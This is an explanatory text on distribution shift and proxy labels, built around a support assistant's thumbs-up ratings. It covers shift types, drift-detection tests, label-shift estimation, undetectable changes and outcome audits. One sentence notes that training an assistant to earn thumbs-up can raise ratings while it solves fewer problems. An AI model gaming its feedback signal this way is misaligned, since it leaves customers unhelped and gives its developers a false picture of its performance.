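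Castro and colleagues suggest finding the causal direction by imagining that someone had digitally edited the image before it was labelled, and asking whether the label would change. Editing a photograph of a skin lesion would not change the biopsy result, so predicting that result from the photograph is anticausal. The edit could change a dermatologist's judgement of the photograph as "benign" or "suspicious", so predicting that judgement is causal. A project that uses the dermatologist's judgement as a proxy for cancer involves both directions, because the cancer affects the photograph and the photograph affects the judgement. A rise in cancer among the patients would be label shift in the target, while a more cautious dermatologist would be a measurement shift.

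For the support assistant, the customer's message comes before the outcome, so the task is causal and label shift is a poor default assumption. If the assistant got better at refunds and nothing else, refund requests would make up a larger share of its solved conversations. That would change P(X|Y*), which label shift assumes stays fixed.

The names for these shifts are confusing. Lee and colleagues list "prior probability shift", "target shift" and "class prior change" as other names for label shift, so "target shift" in a statistics paper doesn't mean a target change in the sense used here. Some writers also use "label shift" loosely. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) introduces it as any change in the distribution of labels, without requiring P(X|Y*) to stay the same. A rise in thumbs-up from 62% to 69% would then count as label shift whatever its cause. People also sometimes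 use the term for a change in what the labels mean, as the phrase seems to suggest. That is a measurement shift, and a correction designed for label shift would give the wrong answer.

*Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) suggests that covariate shift and label shift are the most popular assumptions because they are intuitive and easy to compute with. Those reasons don't make the assumptions likely to be true of a particular system.

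### Three explanations for the same rise in ratings

Suppose the assistant solved 60% of problems in the training data. Customers gave a thumbs-up to 90% of solved cases and 20% of unsolved ones, so the overall rate was 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62%. At least three situations would produce the later rate of 69%.

| Situation | Problems solved | Thumbs-up when solved | Thumbs-up when unsolved | Thumbs-up overall | Share of thumbs-up from solved cases |
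|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 60% | 90% | 20% | 62% | 87% |
| More problems solved | 70% | 90% | 20% | 69% | 91% |
| More praise for unsolved cases | 60% | 90% | 37.5% | 69% | 78% |
| Fewer problems solved, and much more praise for unsolved cases | 50% | 90% | 48% | 69% | 65% |

A manager who sees only the ratings would be pleased in all three situations, including the one where the assistant has got worse. Training an assistant to earn thumbs-up can itself cause that situation.

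A rate of 69% has many other possible explanations. Even if solved cases still get a thumbs-up 90% of the time, the share of problems solved could be anywhere from zero to about 77%. A steady rate doesn't prove that nothing has changed, either. The rate would have stayed at 62% if the assistant had solved only 50% of problems and unsolved cases had got a thumbs-up 34% of the time.

The developers could work out the share of solved problems if they knew that the measurement process hadn't changed. They would subtract the 20% rate for unsolved cases from the new overall rate, and divide by the gap between the rates for solved and unsolved cases:

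(0.69 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 70%

Choi uses the same reasoning for pollution. If a sensor still responds in the same way to a given pollution level and weather, its new readings can show how pollution has changed without new reference measurements. This method works only if the readings or ratings distinguish the possible outcomes. If customers pressed thumbs-up equally often for solved and unsolved cases, the gap in the formula would be zero and the ratings would be useless. A small gap magnifies errors. An error of one point in the overall rate changes the estimate by 1.4 points when the gap is 70 points, but by 10 points when the gap is 10.

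When there are extra outcomes, several sets of outcome frequencies can fit the new inputs equally well. Lee and colleagues construct such a case with three possible outcomes and an input that takes only two values. The same thing can happen with support problems. Suppose some are only half solved, and those get a thumbs-up 55% of the time. A thumbs-up rate of 69% would then fit both an assistant that fully solves 70% of problems and fails on the rest, and one that fully solves 40% and half solves the other 60%.

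The probability that a thumbs-up comes from a solved case can also change while the measurement process stays the same. If the assistant now solves 70% of problems, 91% of thumbs-up come from solved cases, up from 87%, even though customers respond to each outcome as before. Choi makes this point about sensors, whose readings can support a different prediction when pollution levels change.

The assumption that measurement is stable may not hold outside the laboratory. Choi tested prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the true value a stated share of the time. On real air-quality data with artificial changes that kept the sensors' behaviour fixed, the method's intervals contained the true value more often than those from a standard covariate-shift correction, although they were wider. When Choi tested the method across a shift from spring to autumn, or from one year to the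 next, the intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have. These results don't identify the cause, but they are a good reason to check a sensor before assuming it is stable.

### A fixed measurement process with a new mix of customers

The ratings can also become less informative without any customer changing their behaviour. Suppose the assistant solves 60% of problems for both new and long-standing customers, and both groups give a thumbs-up to 90% of solved cases. But long-standing customers give a thumbs-up to only 10% of unsolved cases, while new customers do so for 60%, perhaps because they don't yet realise the reply was wrong.

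If 20% of customers are new, unsolved cases get a thumbs-up 20% of the time, as in the training data. If the company grows quickly and 55% of its customers are new, the thumbs-up rate for unsolved cases rises to 37.5% and the overall thumbs-up rate reaches 69%, although the assistant solves as many problems as before. The measurement was uneven from the start, and the change in customers increased the effect of that unevenness. Castro and colleagues mention the term "differential" for a proxy that depends on other variables as well as the target.

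A model that predicts thumbs ratings would not reveal this, because it would correctly predict thumbs-up rates of 58% for long-standing customers and 78% for new ones, both before and after the growth. A developer who checked only the relation between inputs and labels would find no change.

If the company doesn't record which users are new, the same event looks like a measurement shift, because similar messages with the same outcome now get more thumbs-up ratings. Whether a change counts as covariate shift therefore depends on which inputs the developers have. Before concluding that the measurement has changed, they should check whether the distribution of some unrecorded variable has changed.

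The group of customers who leave ratings may also have changed. Suppose all customers were once equally likely to leave a rating, but those with unsolved problems become about a third less likely to do so. The assistant still solves 60% of problems, but solved cases make up 70% of rated conversations, and 69% of rated conversations get a thumbs-up. Castro and colleagues treat this kind of selection separately from other shifts because it comes from how people collect the data and can occur even when the population stays the same.

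### When the input records are wrong

Recorded inputs can change when the real ones haven't. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. Recorded activity can fall because people are listening less, in which case more of them will leave. It can also fall because a failed join between two database tables fills in zeros for people who are listening as much as ever.

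Leest and colleagues simulated both events and tried to estimate the model's F1-score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, without using any new outcomes. One method gives more weight to old records that resemble the new ones, which makes sense if people's behaviour has changed. Another matches new records to old ones and keeps the old outcomes, which makes sense if only the recording has changed. The table shows how far, on average, each estimate was from the true score.

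| What happened | Assume no change | Reweight old records | Match records and keep old outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well for the event it was designed for, but on the other event it did worse than assuming that nothing had changed. When both events happened together, neither method did better than that assumption. The errors come from one dataset with simulated faults, so their exact sizes may differ in other systems.

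Leest and colleagues leave out faults in recording outcomes, because these affect only how a company measures the performance of a model already in use. That is reasonable for their purpose, but ignoring such faults wouldn't be safe for the support assistant if the company keeps retraining it on new thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because each fault in the ratings would then affect the next version.

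### Which shifts are common

Research on distribution shift has concentrated on changes in the inputs. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues asked whether this focus matches the shifts that occur in real tables of census and traffic data. They trained models on one place or period and tested them on another, then examined 169 pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points.

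To divide each fall between the inputs and the relation of outcome to input, they used a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). It compares the two places on kinds of input that are common in both. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of an input in each place, its weight in the comparison is proportional to

p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

An input gets a large weight only if it is common in both the old place and the new one. If a model does worse in the new place even on these shared inputs, the same inputs must lead to different outcomes there.

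In 87% of the pairs, most of the fall in accuracy came from a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, according to the paper's detailed results. Its introduction puts the share at 80%. An income model trained in California lost 10 points of accuracy in Puerto Rico, and 89% of that loss came from the changed relation. For a model of taxi journeys moved from New York to Bogotá, all of the loss did.

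Liu and colleagues think the reason is missing information. A census record doesn't describe the local economy, so two people with identical records can have very different incomes in different places. A photograph usually contains most of what a person needs to label it, so the relation between image and label is more stable unless the labelling is very noisy. A support conversation seems more like the census record, because the text often doesn't show whether the advice worked.

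Later work found the same pattern. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, by Zeng, Liu and colleagues, analysed 7,650 pairs from three sets of tabular data. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), is an expanded version of the original study, last revised in August 2025, and covered 172 pairs from eight datasets. It also found that methods designed to be robust to shifts did no better than ordinary ones. But these studies share authors and some of their data, so they are weaker confirmation than studies by three independent teams would be.

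Most of the comparisons were also between places. The original study's comparison over time, which used 2010 data to predict public insurance coverage in 2017, gave the opposite result. Accuracy fell by 6.4 points, and only 13% of that drop came from a changed relation. A company that follows one product from month to month may be closer to this case, although a single example is weak evidence. None of these counts separate target change from measurement shift, because they use one recorded outcome for each case. A real change in people's lives would therefore look the same as a change in how outcomes were recorded.

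### Measuring the size of a shift

Concept shift is hard to measure when the new inputs are unlike the old ones. Suppose the support company trained its assistant on English messages and then opens in Japan. It has no old outcomes for Japanese messages, so nobody can tell whether the relation between these messages and their outcomes has changed. Chen and Xia (2026) prove in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the usual definition of concept shift fails here, because its value depends on quantities that the old data do not constrain at all.

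Their solution is to pair old inputs with new ones that are as similar as possible, using a technique called entropic optimal transport, which finds a cheap way to rearrange one distribution into another. The cost of the rearrangement measures covariate shift. The difference between the outcomes within the pairs measures concept shift. They then prove a limit on how badly a model can do on the new data:

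new error ≤ old error + A · (covariate shift) + B · (concept shift)

The number A depends on how sharply the model's predictions change with its input and on how sharply the error changes with the prediction. B depends on how sharply the error changes with the true outcome.

Chen and Xia tested this on data from a public competition to predict the heat stability of enzymes, in which thousands of participants had struggled to build a model that worked on new enzyme families. They used 60 families as the old data and 120 as the new. The limit followed the model's actual error fairly closely, and it indicated that concept shift was the main cause of the failure. On photographs, cartoons and other pictures, the limit was much looser but still tended to rise and fall with the error.

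The method needs labels from both the old and the new data, and noisy labels inflate its estimate of concept shift. Suppose nothing has changed and every conversation has a 62% chance of a thumbs-up, whatever the message. Two paired conversations would still have different ratings 47% of the time, so the method would estimate a concept shift of 0.47 when the true value is zero. Chen and Xia show that the inflation is limited by how unpredictable the labels are, and they expect it to be modest when the inputs predict the labels well. This is plausible for enzyme measurements but doubtful for thumbs-up ratings. If the labels are proxies, the method also measures the shift in the proxy, which may differ from the shift in the target.

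### What each kind of new data can reveal

The developers can tell from new messages that customers are making more refund requests, but not whether a given request now ends differently. They can tell from new ratings that the same kind of message gets more thumbs-up. To find out whether the assistant is solving more problems, they have to check some outcomes, for instance by phoning customers a week later.

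Suppose a separate survey of outcomes shows that the assistant still solves 60% of problems, while the thumbs-up rate is 69%. The developers would know that ratings had become more generous, but not whether this was for solved or unsolved cases. Solved cases might get a thumbs-up 90% of the time and unsolved cases 37.5%. Or solved cases might always get one and unsolved cases 22.5% of the time, which would be far less worrying. Only an audit sample, which records both the outcome and the rating for the same conversations, can distinguish these possibilities.

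| New data | What it can show directly | What it can show with a further assumption | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs alone | A change in the mix of recorded inputs | How often each outcome occurs, if label shift holds and the inputs distinguish the outcomes | Whether the same input now has a different outcome or label, and whether the records are correct |
| Inputs and proxy labels | Whether the same kind of input now gets different labels | A target change, if the measurement process is unchanged and the label distinguishes the outcomes | How much of the change comes from the target and how much from the measurement |
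| Inputs and target measurements | Whether the same kind of input now has different outcomes | A measurement shift, if proxy labels from comparable cases no longer fit the old rates | How often each outcome now gets each label |
| Inputs, proxy labels and target measurements for the same cases | Changes in all three factors | Changes in the wider population, if the sample represents it | Changes too small for the sample to detect, and errors in the target measurements themselves |

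## Detecting change without measuring the target

A company has to wait for outcomes, or pay someone to check them, to find out whether its assistant still solves problems. Lenders, for example, typically wait 12 to 36 months after making a loan to learn whether the borrower repaid, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026). New applications, messages and ratings arrive every day at no extra cost, so developers can compare them with older ones to look for signs of trouble. This catches many changes early, but some harmful changes do not show up in these data.

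### Setting up a monitor

The developers first choose a reference window, a period whose data represent normal conditions. For the support assistant, a sensible choice is a month in which someone checked whether it solved customers' problems. A monitor can only detect differences from the reference data, so if the assistant was already doing badly that month, a steady reading doesn't mean it is doing well now.

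Developers then choose a representation, meaning the numbers to compare. Messages are too varied to compare word for word, so developers might use each message's length, its topic or a model's output for it. They also need a statistical test and a false-alarm rate, which is how often the test will raise an alarm when nothing has changed. At a rate of 5%, a weekly test would raise two or three false alarms a year. Collecting more new data before each test makes the test more sensitive but delays the alarm.

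The developers also have to decide how to respond to an alarm. For example, one person might read 50 of the new messages while another phones some customers. It is best to agree on this in advance, because people easily ignore an alarm that has no agreed response.

### Comparing old and new data

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution. It produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the distribution had not changed. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when the p-value is below 0.05.

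The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares a single feature, such as message length. For each length z, F(z) is the share of messages that are no longer than z. The test finds the largest gap between the old and new shares:

D = maximum over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

Suppose 40% of old messages and 55% of new ones have at most 20 words, and the gap is smaller at every other length. D, the largest gap, is then 0.15. Raising an alarm at the 5% level requires a D of about 0.19 with 100 messages in each set, but only about 0.06 with 1,000.

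A developer who tests 32 unrelated features at the 5% level has an 81% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction lowers this chance to at most 5% by dividing the level by the number of tests, so the monitor raises an alarm only if some feature has a p-value below 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. The stricter threshold also makes the monitor miss more real changes.

Testing features one at a time can also miss a change in how they combine. Suppose half of all messages are about refunds, half are angry, and the two used to be unrelated. If every angry message is now about a refund, and every refund message is angry, the total for each feature is still half. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features together:

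MMD² = (average similarity of two old messages) + (average similarity of two new messages) − 2 · (average similarity of an old and a new message)

A common measure of similarity is exp(−d²/σ), where d is the distance between the two messages' features and σ sets the scale. If old and new messages come from the same distribution, the three averages cancel out apart from chance variation. To get a p-value, developers pool the messages, repeatedly split them at random, and count how often a random split gives a value at least as large as the actual split between old and new.

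A monitor can also train a classifier to tell old messages from new ones, using half of each set for training and the rest for testing. If nothing has changed, the classifier can do no better than chance. Suppose it labels 116 of 200 test messages correctly. Chance alone would give a result at least that far from 100 only about 3% of the time, so the monitor would raise an alarm. Staff can then read the messages the classifier most confidently labels as new to see what has changed.

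### How often the tests detect a change

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these tests on two sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of photographs. They altered the new images in known ways, for example by adding noise, rotating them or removing some images of one class. They counted how often each test detected the change at a 5% false-alarm rate. The table shows some of their detection rates, averaged over all the alterations.

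| Test and representation | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on an image classifier's outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on a compressed version of the image | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method overall applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, with the Bonferroni correction, to the class probabilities from an ordinary image classifier. A company that already runs a classifier can therefore use its outputs for monitoring. The researchers were surprised that such simple tests did about as well as MMD, which becomes slow on large samples.

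Detection rates varied widely around these averages, depending on the alteration. With 1,000 images, the best method detected strong noise 87% of the time, the removal of images from one class 40% of the time, and the faintest noise only 10% of the time. Even using 10,000 images didn't improve the last figure. The experiments used artificial changes to images, so the percentages are a poor guide to how well the tests would work on support messages.

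### Estimating how often each outcome occurs

If label shift holds, developers can estimate the new frequency of each outcome as well as detect a change. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical hospital that trains a pneumonia model in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. By January the model flags 5% of patients. The true rate could be higher or lower than 5%, because the model misses some cases and flags some healthy people. The paper's method, Black Box Shift Estimation, uses the model's past errors to estimate the true rate.

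Suppose the clinic from the previous section has a model that flags every patient with both a cough and a fever. The clinic tests the model on summer patients who were not in the training data, and records how often each prediction occurs with each outcome. The table of these frequencies is called the confusion matrix, C.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4% | 9.5% |
| Not flagged | 1% | 85.5% |

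In winter the clinic runs the same model on new patients, whose diagnoses it doesn't know, and the model flags 24% of them. Under label shift, patients with pneumonia have the same symptoms as before. The model is a fixed program, so it flags the same share of them as before, and likewise for patients without pneumonia. If Ŷ is the model's prediction, the law of total probability gives

P_new(Ŷ=i) = Σ_j P_old(Ŷ=i | Y*=j) · P_new(Y*=j)

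Let w_j be the new frequency of outcome j divided by its old frequency, and let m_i be the share of new patients who get prediction i. Since P_old(Ŷ=i | Y*=j) equals C_ij divided by the old frequency of outcome j, the equation becomes

m_i = Σ_j C_ij · w_j, or in matrix form, m = C·w, so w = C⁻¹·m

For the clinic, this means solving two equations:

0.04 · w₁ + 0.095 · w₀ = 0.24

0.01 · w₁ + 0.855 · w₀ = 0.76

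The solution is w₁ = 4 for pneumonia and w₀ = 0.84 for no pneumonia. Pneumonia is four times as common in winter as in summer, up from 5% to 20%. To correct the model, the clinic retrains it on the summer data but gives each patient with pneumonia a weight of 4 and each patient without it 0.84. The estimated chance that a patient with a cough and fever has pneumonia then rises from 30% to 67%, which is the correct winter figure.

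The method works here even though 70% of the patients the model flagged in summer were healthy. An inaccurate model is acceptable if its predictions distinguish the outcomes. If it flagged the same share of patients with and without pneumonia, the matrix would have no inverse and the equations would have no unique solution. Every outcome must also appear in the old data. Lipton and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the squared error in the estimated weights is very likely to be below

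(constant / s²) · (‖w‖² · log n / n + k · log m / m)

Here n and m are the numbers of old and new cases, k is the number of possible outcomes, ‖w‖ is the length of the vector of true weights, and s is the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix. The value of s approaches zero as the model loses the ability to distinguish some outcomes. The error therefore falls with more data and rises with a weaker model. The estimated weight for a rare outcome can be negative, in which case the algorithm sets it to zero.

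In one experiment, Lipton and colleagues removed some of the fives from a set of handwritten digits. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the model's predictions detected the change more often than a leading test on the pixels, and almost as often as a test that used the true labels. In another experiment, the method estimated the weights more accurately with more data, while the main alternative became too slow beyond about 8,000 images. The corrected classifiers made better predictions under shift. But the researchers created each shift by resampling the digits or photographs according to their labels, so the label shift assumption was true by design. They warn that correcting a model when nothing has changed can make it worse, and suggest correcting it only after a test detects a shift.

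### Treating a thumbs-up as a prediction

The support company could use the same method with each customer's thumb as the prediction and "solved" or "unsolved" as the outcome. It needs an old confusion matrix, which it can get only by checking some outcomes. In the training data, 54% of conversations were solved with a thumbs-up, 6% solved with a thumbs-down, 8% unsolved with a thumbs-up and 32% unsolved with a thumbs-down. The thumbs-up rate is now 69%, so the equations are

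0.54 · w₁ + 0.08 · w₀ = 0.69

0.06 · w₁ + 0.32 · w₀ = 0.31

The solution is w₁ = 1.17 and w₀ = 0.75. Multiplying 1.17 by the old rate of 60% gives an estimate of 70% for the share of problems the assistant now solves. This matches the previous section's calculation and relies on the same assumption, that customers respond to each outcome as they did before. If they have become more generous when their problems aren't solved, the true figure could be 60% or 50%, and the method would still return 70%.

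The clinic's model was a fixed program, so its error rates could change only if the patients' symptoms did. Customers, however, may change how they rate the same result. Two equations with two unknowns will fit almost any thumbs-up rate exactly, so the company would get a warning only if the solution were impossible. For instance, a thumbs-up rate of 95% would imply that the assistant solved 107% of problems.

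Lipton and colleagues suggest a way to test the label shift assumption when the inputs contain more detail. Developers apply the estimated weights to the old inputs and check whether the result resembles the new inputs. The company could do this with the text of its messages. A mismatch would be evidence against label shift, but a match wouldn't show that customers still rate as they used to.

### Estimating accuracy from a model's confidence

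Most classifiers output a confidence with each prediction, which may fall on unfamiliar inputs. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) use these confidences to estimate accuracy on new data without new labels. Suppose a model correctly predicts 800 of 1,000 old test cases. The developers find the confidence level that 800 of those cases exceed, perhaps 0.7. If only 650 of 1,000 new cases exceed 0.7, they estimate that accuracy has fallen to 65%.

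Some predictions above the threshold are wrong and some below it are right. In the old data, 60 of the 800 confident predictions might be wrong, and 60 of the 200 less confident ones might be right. The two groups cancel out, so the estimate is correct. The method assumes that they will also cancel out in the new data. If the model becomes confidently wrong about a new kind of message, they won't cancel out, and the estimate will be too high.

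This often works well for images. On new versions of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the estimate was off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6 points for averaging the model's confidence. The method did much worse when the new images contained kinds of object that were missing from training but belonged to familiar broad classes. Its average error then ranged from about 7 to 18 points, which was still lower than the error of the other methods Garg and colleagues tried.

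They also prove that no method can estimate accuracy correctly for every classifier without an assumption about the shift. The clinic's winter data show why. If the rise in coughs and fevers is label shift, the summer rule of flagging patients with these symptoms is right for 88% of winter patients. If the symptoms became more common for some other reason, and the chance of pneumonia given those symptoms stayed at 30%, the change is covariate shift and the rule is right for only 82%. The winter symptoms are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only them and the summer data must give the same estimate for both, and that estimate is wrong in at least one.

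Like held-out accuracy, the estimate shows how well the model predicts the proxy label, not how well it predicts the target.

### Changes that no test can detect

Some harmful changes are undetectable without outcomes, however sophisticated the test. Let O be all the data the developers observe in a month. Any test divides the possible values of O into those that raise an alarm and those that don't, so let R be the set that raises an alarm. In world A nothing has changed. In world B the assistant solves fewer problems, but O has the same distribution as in world A. Then

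P_B(alarm) = P_B(O is in R) = P_A(O is in R) = P_A(alarm)

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate in world A therefore detects the change in world B only 5% of the time, which is no better than chance. This holds for every possible R, so neither a different test nor more data of the same kind can help. The proof also covers tests that use random numbers, since those numbers can be included in O.

World B is easy to construct if the developers observe only messages. The company might tighten its refund rules while customers keep sending the same requests, which changes P(Y*|X) but not P(X). Adding a fixed model's predictions or confidence to O doesn't help the developers detect this change, because the model computes them from the messages.

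The problem remains even with new ratings. If customers rate a reply before finding out whether its advice works, their ratings don't depend on the outcome, and the two worlds can agree on every message and rating while differing only in P(Y*|X). If ratings do depend on the outcome, a fall in solved problems would normally lower the thumbs-up rate, but a measurement shift can cancel this out. In one of the previous section's examples, the thumbs-up rate stayed at 62% even though the assistant solved fewer problems. If that happened for every kind of message, the messages and ratings would be the same in both worlds.

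The proof applies only to changes that don't affect any of the observed data, and many harmful changes do affect it. For example, customers whose problems remain unsolved may write again, so a record of repeat messages could distinguish the two worlds. But that record would be another proxy, and it would mislead the company if frustrated customers began to leave instead of writing back.

Developers who have true outcomes may still miss a change if they use them only to track a model's error rate. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) warn in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* that a model's errors are only loosely connected to changes in the relation between input and outcome. Suppose an assistant receives equal numbers of refund and password messages, and a model predicts "solved" for all of them. If the assistant used to solve 70% of refund problems and 60% of password problems,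 and these rates swap, the model's error rate stays at 35%.

### Tests of the limit in 2026

Two 2026 studies illustrate the limit with real data. In one, Solozobov used 1.37 million loans, training a simple model to predict defaults on loans from 2008 and monitoring it on loans up to 2018. Four monitors tracked the borrowers' details and the model's scores without using outcomes. Flipping the default label on up to 25% of a year's loans, while leaving the borrowers' details unchanged, did not change any of the four readings in any year. Adding random noise to borrowers' incomes and debts did change them, but flipping labels as well made no further difference.

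Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, tried to detect a model's failure by pooling predictions of its error on individual cases. The study measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On corrupted photographs, pooling over 10,000 images gave an AUROC of 0.955, but when only the labels changed, the AUROC was exactly 0.500.

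These results of exactly zero and 0.500 follow from the proof, because a monitor that never receives the labels can't respond to a change in them. They confirm that the software leaked no labels to the monitors, but they don't measure how often real changes leave the inputs untouched.

Sanderink's results for stocks are more informative about real changes. The model ranked up to 100 American companies by expected return, and its rankings stopped working in 2021 and 2024 without a rise in market volatility. Pooled error predictions identified the model's bad days with an AUROC of only about 0.55, while an index built from the performance of the model's past rankings reached 0.72. But the trading rule that used this index also earned less for the risk it took than the model did without it, so better detection didn't improve trading decisions. The study simulates trades on historical data for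 one narrow group of companies, so the figures may not apply elsewhere.

### Visible changes that a monitor misses

A monitor can also miss a change that is obvious in the data, because its representation discards the relevant information. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) constructs an extreme example with a monitor that receives both an input x and its label y. The monitor scores each pair by how likely y was for that x in the old data, then makes a series of bets that the new scores will be unusually high or low compared with the old ones. A large gain from these bets is evidence of change.

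In the old data, x and y both averaged 0 and typically varied by about 1, and y tended to rise by half as much as x. The monitor's scores depended only on that relation. When both averages moved to 2, the monitor's stake grew by a factor of more than 10²⁵⁵. When the average of x moved to 20 and that of y to 10, the monitor detected nothing, although the old and new points formed two completely separate clusters. This larger move preserved the relation, so the distribution of the scores didn't change.

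In this example, the inputs changed while P(Y|X) stayed the same, and predictions of y remained as good as before. Solozobov's paper mistakenly describes it as a change in P(Y|X) with the inputs held fixed. A better monitor can detect this change, unlike the undetectable ones above. Hallberg Szabadváry shows that adding a score for how far a point lies from the old average would detect it.

No single score can detect every change, according to *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026). The paper demonstrates this with images of digits altered in ways that a person can see but that don't change the monitor's score. An attacker who knew the score could make such changes deliberately. Using several scores can detect more kinds of change, but each extra test requires a stricter threshold to limit false alarms.

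### Alarms about harmless changes

The opposite error is to raise an alarm about a real change that does no harm. Rabanser and colleagues trained a model on photographs of objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs taken from the other. Their tests detected the difference, but the model was just as accurate. The tests also detected a difference (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰) between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, which researchers usually assume come from the same distribution. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, but this had no worrying effect on accuracy.

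A small p-value means a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it may still be tiny. With 100,000 messages in each set, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raises an alarm for a gap of only 0.6 percentage points. Solozobov cites Eck and others' study of supply-chain models, in which every such test was highly significant and none of the differences mattered in practice. Developers can reduce these alarms by also requiring a minimum difference, though they need some evidence about which sizes do harm.

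A monitor can also become useless because its alarm never stops. In Solozobov's loan data, the combined alarm was at its highest severity every year from 2011 onwards, before any artificial damage was added. From 2012, all four monitors were over their thresholds, so adding damage couldn't raise the combined score. In 2013, for example, the added noise raised two of the four individual readings, but the other two fell. Borrowers and lending standards had changed a lot since 2008, and a more recent reference window would have reduced these alarms. But a window that keeps moving forward can hide a slow decline, because each month looks much like the one before.

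Harmless changes can easily outnumber harmful ones. Suppose a harmful change occurs in 2% of weeks and a harmless one in 10%, and a test detects 70% of each with a 5% false-alarm rate in the remaining weeks. Only about one alarm in nine would come from a harmful change. Retraining the assistant after every alarm would usually waste effort, and could do damage if the new ratings had become less reliable.

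A response that takes less work is to check outcomes for a few cases. Rabanser and colleagues suggest starting with the cases that a classifier most confidently identifies as new, and comparing the model's accuracy on them with its old accuracy. In their experiments, this required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images in the sample. For the support assistant, someone would have to find out whether the problems were solved, because checking the model against new thumbs ratings would test only the proxy. Solozobov also recommends periodic audits with true outcomes, which a company should carry out even when no monitor has raised an alarm.

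## Auditing the label against a sample of target measurements

The assistant's thumbs-up rate rose from 62% to 69%, but with those ratings it could now be solving 70%, 60% or 50% of problems. To find out which, the company can sample conversations, check whether the assistant solved each problem, and compare the results with the ratings. A few hundred conversations are usually enough.

### Drawing the sample

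The developers first decide which cases the audit should describe. They must sample from all conversations, including unrated ones, to learn how the assistant serves all its customers, but they can sample from just the rated ones to check the thumbs ratings. Suppose there were 20,000 rated conversations that month, and software picks 200 at random, each with the same chance. Complaints or conversations that staff remember would be easier to collect, but they would make the assistant look worse than it is.

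An auditor then phones each customer a week after the conversation. The auditor shouldn't see the thumb beforehand, because it could sway their judgment in doubtful cases and make the label look more accurate than it is. The rule for "solved" should also match the one used in the reference month. Otherwise, stricter judging could be mistaken for a decline in the assistant's performance.

Some customers won't answer. If the company reaches 180 of the 200 and finds 108 solved problems, the rate among those reached is 60%. The rate for all 200 would be 54% if the assistant solved none of the other 20 customers' problems, and 64% if it solved all of them. It is better to keep trying those 20 than to call 20 replacements. Replacements would restore the sample size, but people who answer the phone may differ from people who don't.

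Suppose the company eventually reaches everyone and gets these results.

| | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 106 | 12 | 118 |
| Unsolved | 30 | 52 | 82 |
| Total | 136 | 64 | 200 |

The assistant solved 59% of these problems. Customers gave a thumbs-up in 90% of the solved cases, the same as in the training data, and in 37% of the unsolved ones, up from 20%. Customers have therefore probably become more generous towards replies that don't help.

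### How many cases to audit

Another random sample would give a slightly different answer. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. If p is the true share of solved problems and n is the number of audits, then

standard error = √(p · (1 − p) / n)

For p = 60% and n = 200, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 7 points, on either side of the estimate. If the assistant really solves 60% of problems, the interval will exclude 70% in roughly four samples out of five.

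To choose a sample size, the developers can turn the formula round. For a margin of w on either side,

n = 1.96² · p · (1 − p) / w²

A margin of error of 7 points requires about 190 audits, 3 points about 1,000, and 1 point about 9,200. The number of conversations in the month hardly matters, so 200 audits give almost the same margin for 2 million conversations as for 20,000.

Comparing two audits takes more data than estimating a single rate, because both audits have sampling error. Suppose the company audited 200 conversations in the reference month and 200 now, and the true rate fell from 60% to 50%. The difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a standard test at the 5% level would detect the fall only about half the time.

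An audit that is large enough overall can still be too small to measure error within small groups. A group that makes up 5% of customers would contribute about 10 cases, with a standard error of about 15 points. The audit could therefore miss the most serious fault, since the racial gap in the hospital's cost label appeared only when researchers compared groups.

### When the target arrives late or auditors disagree

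Some outcomes take months to appear, and the main danger is counting only those that arrive first. Suppose customers know within a day that a fix has worked but need a week to find out that one has failed. An audit on the third day would include most of the successes and few of the failures. The company should set a waiting time and count only the cases in which that much time has passed since the fix.

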